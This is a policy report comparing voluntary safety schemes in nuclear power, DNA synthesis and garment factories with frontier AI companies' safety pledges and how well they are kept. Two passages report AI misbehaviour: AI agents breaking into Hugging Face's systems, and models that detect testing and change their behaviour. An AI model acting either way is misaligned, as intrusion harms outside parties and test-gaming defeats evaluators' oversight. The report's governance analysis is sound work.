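INPO's process is more demanding than Responsible Care's certification of management systems. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called it "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview with Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

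Members must also tell INPO when something goes wrong, within six working days in the most urgent cases. INPO looks for patterns and can issue recommendations that every member must follow. Members may not use what they learn from one another to gain a competitive advantage.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine its members. If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the utility's chief executive, then with its board, and INPO can then suspend the utility's membership. These steps matter more because other organizations use INPO's findings, including Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, which receives the evaluation reports of the members it covers. A plant's rating affects both its premium and its coverage, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Neglecting INPO's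 standards therefore has a financial cost for a utility even if no other utility complains.

The other is the NRC, which licenses plants and can punish them. It recognizes the training standards of an accrediting board that INPO supports and uses operating data that INPO collects. If INPO finds that a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC is told.

INPO's scores are confidential. INPO argues that plant staff would be less frank if outsiders could read its reports. But secrecy prevents the public from checking whether INPO is as strict as it claims, or whether a particular plant keeps getting poor marks.

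### Did INPO make the plants safer?

The nuclear industry's record improved greatly. In the 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. Thirty years after INPO's founding, the figures were 91 per cent and zero, according to the CSIS slides. But these figures compare the industry only with its own past, and much else changed after 1979, so they don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

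David and colleagues carried out a more careful study of 47 plants between 1976 and 1991. They measured the risk that a running plant would have an unplanned outage, meaning a shutdown caused by a fault or an operator's mistake. Most such outages begin with a scram, a rapid shutdown of the reactor. Scrams put great stress on equipment, and a safety system could fail during each one.

| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
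|---|---|---|---|
| Average time between outages of any kind | 26 days | 33 days | 53 days |
| Unplanned outages per year of operation | about 10 | about 7.5 | about 4.2 |

The second row follows from their figures on how long plants ran and how each run ended. Simple rates like these can mislead, because a plant is more likely to fail at some points in its refuelling and repair cycle than at others. After adjusting for this, David and colleagues found that most of the fall in risk came after 1985 and that it was concentrated in plants that had been especially prone to outages before the accident. Most of the other plants showed no significant improvement.

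An industry body that concentrates on weak performers might produce this pattern, but so might a regulator that does the same. In the late 1980s, the NRC's closer monitoring led to shutdowns of several years at plants it considered unsafe. Some of the worst plants had probably been unlucky in the 1970s and would have improved anyway.

David and colleagues credit efforts led by the NRC, which issued its own plan of action the year after the accident. Both the NRC and INPO pushed utilities to train their operators better. The number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988, while the number of operating plants grew by about two thirds over the decade. Nobody can say how many of those simulators the utilities would have bought without INPO. Because every utility joined almost at once, researchers cannot compare members with outsiders, which they could do for Responsible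 Care.

People in the industry don't credit INPO with the whole improvement either. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) lists INPO alongside the utilities' own safety culture and a strong regulator. Ellis, a former head of INPO, told a Stanford audience that self-regulation was "not perfect and not sufficient".

Nuclear utilities also had a financial reason to comply that chemical firms often lacked. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram (an emergency reactor shutdown) costs about $10 million. By that estimate, a plant that went from seven scrams a year to none would save $70 million, and two such plants would save more than INPO's entire budget. Much of what INPO asks for therefore benefits the plant financially, while a chemical firm may get no similar return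 from cutting toxic emissions.

### Newcomers to nuclear power

Companies that have never run a reactor are less convinced. Camacho found that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully, because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

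These companies are not breaking a rule that binds other suppliers, and most are years away from generating electricity. Eleven suppliers belong to the programme, and Place said INPO was talking to most of the leading developers. But the start-ups have little experience of the savings that persuaded the utilities, and they may regard INPO as more red tape. They also benefit from a good safety record they did nothing to build, and an accident at one of them could damage the reputation of every utility.

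The NRC could make the problem worse by inspecting plants less often, as it plans to do. Nieh has defended the plan by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But if utilities stay committed to INPO partly because they fear the NRC, fewer inspections would weaken the voluntary scheme the NRC is relying on.

### DNA synthesis and the seller who does not ask

Laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Most orders are harmless, but someone could try to buy the genes of a dangerous virus. A group of suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members have a common protocol for screening both the sequence and the customer, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC)* explains.

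The consortium has long estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A scheme that covered 80 per cent of nuclear plants might prevent most accidents, but the same coverage in gene synthesis may prevent very little misuse, because a customer whom one supplier turns away can try another. Suppose four suppliers in five screen perfectly and the fifth doesn't screen at all. A buyer who tries five at random has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one that doesn't screen, and a buyer who knows which suppliers are outside the consortium can go straight to one of them.

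Outsiders therefore free-ride on the industry's reputation, and they also avoid the cost and delay of screening and can take the orders that members refuse. The Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* describes the voluntary system as having very large gaps. Membership does have some commercial value, since suppliers advertise it to customers, as GENEWIZ does in *Gene Synthesis Services*. But that attracts customers who care about biosecurity, and they aren't the ones screening is meant to stop.

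Members' own screening has also failed tests. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped the DNA, including most of the consortium members in the sample. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that screening software had missed many toxins redesigned by AI tools. After the developers updated their software, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

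These failures came from poor checks, so recruiting the remaining suppliers would not have prevented them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends people to watch how a plant's staff handle a simulated emergency. Someone outside the company could similarly place regular test orders that suppliers should refuse, with a penalty for any that filled them.

Governments have tried to use their purchasing power. A 2024 US framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Under an executive order of May 2025, officials had 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline. Even if it took full effect, such a rule would leave suppliers free to sell unscreened DNA to everyone else. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would place legal obligations on the suppliers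 themselves. Such a law would cover suppliers in Europe that stay out of the voluntary scheme, though buyers could still look for a supplier elsewhere.

### Bangladesh's garment factories after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Western clothing brands bought from thousands of Bangladeshi factories, many in buildings no safer than Rana Plaza. The brands responded with two rival schemes.

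More than 200 brands, most of them European, eventually signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract with two international trade union federations. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up their own scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had fewer than 30 members. Both schemes hired engineers to inspect the factories that supplied their members and required repairs.

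In each scheme, buyers made the promise, but factories had to do most of the work. A factory that refused to make repairs lost the business of every brand in the scheme at once, and each scheme cut off more than 100 factories. The same threat from a single brand would have had less influence, because the factory could have replaced that brand with a less demanding customer.

Under the Accord, unions could take a brand to binding arbitration for breaking its commitments. They brought two cases in 2016, alleging that brands had not made their suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. The Alliance gave unions no such power, so its members answered mainly to one another and to public opinion.

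| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factories covered | about 1,600 | 600 to 700 |
| Share of identified repairs completed | about 85% by May 2018 | 93% by the end of 2018 |

The schemes reported these figures themselves, and the figures do not show that the company-run scheme worked better. The Alliance had fewer factories and half a year longer to finish. A scheme's completion rate also rises if it expels a factory that has made only a few repairs and stops counting it, even though the building is no safer.

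The Alliance's results do not show that the Accord's legal force was unnecessary. Several hundred factories supplied brands in both schemes, so the Accord also helped bring about some of the repairs that the Alliance counted. The Alliance's members also knew that campaigners would compare them with the Accord. A company-run scheme without a stricter rival might have achieved less.

Factories outside both schemes provide a rough comparison. About 1,500 of them came under a government inspection programme, where repairs went much more slowly. Many were smaller and poorer than the factories that supplied Western brands, which would explain part of the difference. Factories outside the schemes could still sell to buyers who had signed neither agreement, and an expelled factory could seek work from those buyers or as a subcontractor. But they gained less from staying outside than DNA suppliers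 that do not screen, because the largest and most reliable customers had mostly joined one of the schemes.

### The schemes side by side

| | INPO | Gene synthesis consortium | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined | Every US nuclear utility | About 80% of capacity, by its own estimate | More than 200 brands | Fewer than 30 brands |
| Who checks | INPO staff and experts from other utilities | Mainly each supplier, on its own orders | Engineers working for the scheme | Engineers working for the scheme |
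| Cost of a breach | Higher premiums, pressure on executives, suspension | Little beyond loss of membership | Factory loses its buyers; brand faces arbitration | Factory loses its buyers |
| What outsiders gain | Start-ups share the industry's good record | Orders that members refuse, and no screening costs | Orders from buyers in neither scheme | Orders from buyers in neither scheme |

In the schemes with better records, the penalty came at least partly from someone with an independent reason to impose it, whereas Responsible Care had no such enforcer. An insurer loses money if a reactor fails, and a clothing brand that has promised safe factories risks its reputation if it keeps buying from a dangerous one. Four schemes are too few to establish which feature matters most, especially as several features tend to occur together.

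### Which of these features does frontier AI share?

Frontier AI has few firms, which should help its voluntary schemes. Nash argues in *Industry Codes of Practice* that trade associations are more likely to write codes where a few large companies dominate, because those companies bear much of the damage to the industry's reputation and can afford a code. The Frontier Model Forum had only six members in June 2026, compared with INPO's 22. But most nuclear utilities were not competing for the same customers when they founded INPO, so they lost little by showing one another their faults. AI laboratories compete directly, and a visiting expert from a rival could learn things far more commercially valuable than a nuclear plant's maintenance procedures.

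Reactor accidents and building collapses are easy to see and to trace to a company. INPO, Responsible Care and both Bangladeshi schemes were each set up after a disaster that frightened the whole industry. The gene synthesis consortium was not, and its members face the weakest penalties of the group. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage all AI developers, which gives them a similar reason to watch one another. Some AI failures would be just as visible, but others, such as a model's help with a crime, might be hard to trace to any developer, in which case neither the public nor an insurer would know whom to blame.

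The nuclear industry also has a common regulator, the NRC, whose licence every plant needs. INPO can be discreet because the NRC can act if persuasion fails. Developers don't need a licence from any American agency to sell a frontier model, so an inspector who found a serious fault would have nobody with comparable powers to report it to. In this respect an AI scheme would be closer to the gene synthesis consortium than to INPO.

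Nash's account of the textile industry shows the strength and the limits of pressure from buyers. The American textile manufacturers' association made its environmental code optional, and about a third of its members adopted it. They tended to be firms that supplied Gap, Levi's and other brands that had their own codes. Chemical distributors went further and promised to stop selling to customers whose practices conflicted with the distributors' code. In Bangladesh, clothing brands could send an engineer to measure the cracks in a wall. Few buyers of AI can inspect a model that way, so most would need someone they trust to do it for them. Even then, the pressure would fall mainly on developers that depend on large, cautious customers, and much less on those that sell to the public or give their models away.

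## Which AI companies have made safety commitments, and have they kept them?

Governments arranged five major sets of safety commitments for AI companies between July 2023 and November 2026. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all five.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
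| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Apple | Yes | No | No | No | No |
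| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, according to AGORA's copy of *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) lists eight more companies that joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

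In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organizations joined later, bringing the total to 20. This is the only one of the five lists that has Chinese developers, including Zhipu.

Two published copies of the Paris call list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and states that the call is still open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, because Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined. It lists nine companies and does not include Sakana AI.

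Whether a company signs seems to depend on which government is asking. Meta and Nvidia signed both White House documents but neither the EU code nor the Paris call. Stanciuc reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but his government did not sign the call. Four of the six companies that had signed the Washington accord did not sign it either, while Microsoft signed the Paris call but not the Washington accord. Amazon's founder and the heads of AMD and Palantir attended the Washington meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times.

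### What the companies promised

| Commitment | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, report what models can and cannot do | None, and no monitoring |
| Seoul, 2024 | Publish a framework for severe risks; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot sufficiently reduce | None |
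| EU code, 2025 | Document models, respect copyright and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce severe risks | Fines under the EU's AI Act, which also binds companies that did not sign |
| White House accord, 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | None announced |
| Paris call, 2026 | Disclose known risks, support outside evaluation where appropriate, be able to shut models down | No sanctions and no timetable |

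The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary in a weaker sense than the other four. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act whether or not they signed the code, and signing gives them an agreed way to show that they meet those duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the law on transparency and copyright. Both companies are still bound by the Act, so the code is a poor example of free-riding.

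The July and September rounds of the 2023 commitments covered different models. In July, the promises about models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it and still keep its promises. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one, which made more sense for firms behind the frontier.

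The one-page accord of September 2026 calls for auditors to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, an auditor could approve a weak system that works as designed. Responsible Care's auditors similarly certified management systems without setting a limit on emissions.

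Each company also chooses its own auditor. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust". These gaps may narrow, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. One duty is already specific, since companies must ensure that their models do not hack into or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. A break-in would show that a company's controls had failed, even if an auditor had approved them.

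President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the accord is worded as if it applied to every company training and deploying frontier models, although only six signed. The Cato Institute, which mostly approves of the accord, asks what would happen if a new frontier laboratory ignored it. A court might eventually treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, but that would require a lawsuit and take years.

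The Paris call is longer, and its promises vary in strength. Developers "commit" to disclosing known risks and to having ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. They only "acknowledge" the danger that someone will strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. (A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model.) The signatories "recognize the value" of better arrangements for reporting serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

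Even the firmer promises have exceptions. A developer has to support outside evaluation only where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and in a way that fits "existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never admitted an outside evaluator could argue that doing so does not fit its existing practices. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards set or recognized by national authorities, but this has little effect in a country without such standards. Stanciuc notes that the call contains no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions.

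### Scoring the White House commitments

The most detailed check on any of these promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the first set, the eight commitments of 2023. It divides them into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

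A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the 117 disagreements.

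| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Small differences in this table mean little. OpenAI finished ahead of Anthropic by a single indicator, worth 3.3 percentage points, and the two scorers initially disagreed about almost a quarter of the scores. But the gap between the top and the bottom is too large to dismiss in this way, since OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators and Apple satisfied four.

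The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. They think the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

By the time of the scoring, six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. These six took the top six places, with an average of 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored below the average of the later signatories. Being large and close to the frontier therefore seems to have mattered more than signing early. The Forum may have helped its members by publishing guidance on carrying out such commitments, but they also had the most staff and money to spend on safety and on writing about it.

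Some scores are low because the promise did not fit the company. Several September signatories mainly build products on other companies' models, so a promise to guard the weights of powerful new models required little of them. Wang and colleagues recommend writing different commitments for different parts of the supply chain.

### Who protects their model weights?

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The 16 companies scored an average of about 17 per cent on the commitment to protect model weights, the lowest for any of the eight commitments. Eleven scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and Apple. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic described a programme to detect insider threats.

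These results do not show that 11 companies left their models unprotected, because a company has good reasons not to tell thieves how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that at least one company had documented each of the three practices, so others could probably reveal more without weakening their security. For example, a company can say that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how it detects threats.

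Companies also scored badly on helping outsiders to report faults in their models, averaging 34 per cent, and eight scored zero. Secrecy is a less convincing excuse here, because a reward for finding faults works only if people know about it.

The companies' results varied more on information sharing. All 16 belonged to a consortium that the US government's AI Safety Institute had set up, which counted as joining a forum for sharing information. Wang and colleagues credited only seven with sharing information about risks through such a forum. They credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing non-public information with the government, because both had agreements that let the institute test their models.

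### When silence counts as failure

The ranking depends on the choice to score undisclosed compliance as zero. A company that carries out 15 of the 30 practices and documents them all would score 50 per cent, while one that carries out 27 but documents only 12 would score 40 per cent.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for using only the companies' own published documents. The companies made their promises in public to win the public's trust, so it is reasonable to expect public evidence. This approach also treats companies alike, because each controls what it publishes, whereas leaks and press coverage would mostly concern the famous ones. But the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on reporting their models' abilities, limits and risks, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing any evidence that it had.

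The method can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many made no models that produce either. Meta's work with child-safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment did not specify how much protection would be enough.

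The scores also do not measure what the commitments achieved. Every company satisfied the indicator on reporting its models' capabilities, but companies also have a commercial reason to do this. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and a developer that never signed might have scored just as well. Studies of Responsible Care could at least compare members with non-members.

An earlier check relied on the companies' own answers. A year after the seven original signatories made their commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked them what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her findings, the companies had made progress on testing their models and labelling their output, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. These results are broadly similar to those of the later check, although the two methods have different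 weaknesses.

### The Seoul promise to publish

The Seoul commitments avoid much of the problem of undisclosed compliance because they require publication. According to the Longterm Wiki, signatories had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks in time for the next summit, which France held in February 2025. A company that did not publish its framework therefore broke the commitment, even if the framework was good.

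Twelve of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by the end of 2025, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The count may omit documents that a company itself regards as its framework, and some of the other eight may have published since. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It said it would publish a revised version within three months, but missed that date and released one in August 2025.

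Stelling and colleagues also assessed the quality of the twelve frameworks, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so about half of what the criteria required was missing from all twelve frameworks. The companies had never agreed to meet these demanding standards, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its commitments.

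According to the UK government's announcement, signatories of the Seoul agreement promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. This promise is central to the agreement, but Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally did not specify the level of capability at which they would pause development. Without that level, outsiders cannot easily tell when the promise applies.

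At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When the magazine asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, the government replied that the later Seoul agreements spoke for themselves.

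### Changing the promise instead of breaking it

A company that finds a commitment too burdensome can withdraw from it, break it, or rewrite it. Rewriting attracts less attention than withdrawing because the company stays on the list of signatories.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic unilaterally promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their dangers. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

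Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead. In this view, if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only a little when one laboratory holds back, which partly supports Kaplan, but the overall risk still falls. His argument is stronger if, as in Polborn's model, the least careful company determines the danger.

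Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read a draft of the new policy. He told *Time* that he understood the change and welcomed the emphasis on reporting, but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

Because Anthropic's rule makes a pause depend on a lead, the promise to pause does not apply when the race is close, which is when a leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes the greatest risks. If three laboratories within a month or two of one another all adopted the rule, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause, however dangerous their models were. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead, based on what it knows of competitors' unreleased models.

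A promise with some condition may still be better than an unconditional one, which can leave competitors with no reason to join, as in the six-firm example. A promise to pause if the other leading laboratories also paused would have met Kaplan's objection and would have applied in a close race. One reason companies do not make this promise may be that they would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

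Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, and the UK government's summary of them contains no exception for a company that is level with its rivals. Whether the new policy is consistent with the commitments depends on what Anthropic counts as sufficient mitigation, which the signatories largely left each company to decide.

### When one laboratory follows another

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic proposed that AI companies slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

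The news agency ANI reported in September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but made no similar promise in that post. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

This looks like the response that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict when a firm's commitment convinces its rivals. But OpenAI matched only the promise to admit evaluators, which does not oblige either company to slow down and requires little of them until the evaluators arrive. OpenAI also had its own reasons to reassure the public. In July its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Duball says the attack set off the latest push for safety.

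No public report yet shows an embedded evaluator working at either company. The companies made their promises only in September, so the lack of reports is not evidence that either has broken its promise. To judge whether the promises are being kept, outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, whether they can see models before release, and whether they can publish their findings without the company's permission. A publicly identified evaluator with that access and freedom to publish could supply the early information about unreleased models that Fudenberg and Koh's analysis suggests laboratories need to pace one another.

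The later agreements require less. Six companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's proposal. It requires an outside auditor or evaluator but does not require the company to give that person a place inside the company. It also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. After the White House meeting, Amodei said that ways to address the risks were "still under discussion", according to Duball. Still, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to some form of outside assessment soon after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised a stronger one. The four companies may have been following their competitors' example, but political pressure after the attack on Hugging Face could explain their agreement just as well.

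Amodei's second step is for companies to coordinate on the speed of AI development. They have not reached an agreement, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to pace development.

Even an evaluator with full access to a model may not learn everything about it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and argues that access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this. INPO's inspectors face a milder version of the problem because the control-room crew may behave better when watched, but the reactor behaves the same. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and rates the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories as the weakest. The ratings are his own, and he warns that other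 analysts might disagree.

### Free-riding, shirking or weak promises?

A company that doesn't sign a commitment is free-riding only if it also leaves safety work to others. Microsoft did not sign the accord, but it had scored 73 per cent on the White House commitments and it signed the Paris call, so it looks more like one of Lenox's loners, at least on the accord. Google's absence from the Paris call is similar, since Google accepted outside auditors in Washington.

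DeepSeek is a better candidate for a free-rider, because it signed none of the five commitments. It can read the safety frameworks and test results that other developers publish, and it gains from any trust in AI that their efforts create. But a list of signatures cannot show how much safety work DeepSeek does, or whether it would do more if the others did less. The evidence of free-riding on these commitments is therefore weak. However, fear of companies that have not made a promise can weaken it, since Anthropic gave its competitors' progress as the reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

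Evidence of shirking requires a clear duty and proof that a signatory did not carry it out. The eight missing Seoul frameworks are the best example, because the duty had a deadline and anyone could check whether it was met. The delay in giving the British institute access to models is another example, though Politico's report covers only the first six months and does not show whether the companies complied later.

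Most of the zero scores in Wang and colleagues' study don't show that a company broke its commitments, because it may have complied in private. The exception is the commitment to report publicly, which a company breaks by not publishing the information. Apple did not report which uses of its models were inappropriate. OpenAI had the highest total score but failed the indicators on reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses. Both companies broke a promise, though in fairly small ways, and that judgment depends on how much detail the scorers thought a report needed.

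OpenAI also got no credit for empowering its trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse of its products. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that the company had ignored employees' concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. The two findings concern different years and perhaps different staff, so one does not confirm the other, but they show how a company can document most of its promises and still fail to act on a warning.

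Many of the other commitments are weak. A company could fully comply with the Paris call without giving a new evaluator access or changing how it reports incidents. The Seoul signatories promised not to build models that were too dangerous, but mostly did not specify what level of danger was too high. The EU code is stronger than either on this point, because a regulator can decide whether a company has done enough.

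The accord may be harder to judge than the 2023 commitments. Auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the companies did not promise to publish the reports. If researchers scored the accord as Wang and colleagues scored the earlier commitments, a company that carried out all four duties in private would get zero, the same score as a company that did nothing.

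## What would make more AI companies join and comply?

An AI company loses little by not joining a safety pledge, and often loses little by ignoring one it has signed. Governments, insurers and the industry could change this.

| Instrument | Acts on | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal action over broken promises | Compliance | Investigations and lawsuits | Companies promise less, or nothing |
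| Law requiring a published safety framework | Joining and compliance | Staff time, legal risk | Companies write weak frameworks |
| Compulsory outside audits | Compliance | Fees, access to secrets | Auditors check a weak standard |
| Compulsory insurance | Joining and compliance | Premiums | Insurers cannot measure the risk or pay for the loss |
| Relief from antitrust law | Joining, and penalties among members | Less competition | The relief shelters a cartel, or private lawsuits continue |

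### Can the Federal Trade Commission act on a broken pledge?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" (quoted in Felstead). The ban can cover voluntary promises. If a company tells customers that an outside evaluator tests every model before release, and then skips the test, it may have deceived them. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions.

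Many AI pledges would be hard to enforce this way. A company that "recognizes the value" of reporting incidents has promised nothing specific. A company that made its promise to governments at a summit could argue that it was not addressing consumers, though that argument would be less convincing if its advertising repeated the promise. A company that announces a change of policy in advance, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, has not obviously misled anyone about what it will do next.

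The FTC has used this power mainly in privacy cases. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken privacy promises to its users. It paid no fine but became subject to an order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. A company might likewise pay little for breaking a safety pledge once and face large penalties only if it did so again.

Enforcement can also deter firms from joining, even if they intend to comply. In the two-firm game with membership worth 3, a firm earned 5 by joining and complying, 7 by joining and doing nothing, and 4 by staying out. Suppose a legal case costs a firm 8, and a member that does nothing has a 50 per cent chance of facing one. Its expected earnings fall from 7 to 3, which is less than it would earn by complying or staying out. But if a firm that intends to comply thinks an accident or a misunderstanding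 gives it a 15 per cent chance of facing the same case, it expects to earn only 3.8 by joining, so it stays out. It joins only if it thinks that chance is below 12.5 per cent.

Websites kept publishing privacy policies after the FTC began to enforce them, which suggests that enforcement may only modestly deter companies from making public commitments. But some laws also came to require such policies, so a company could not avoid the risk of enforcement by not publishing one.

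### Laws that make companies publish a framework and follow it

California has taken the same approach to AI safety. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and review it every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). A large developer can therefore no longer escape scrutiny by publishing nothing, as several signatories of the Seoul commitments did.

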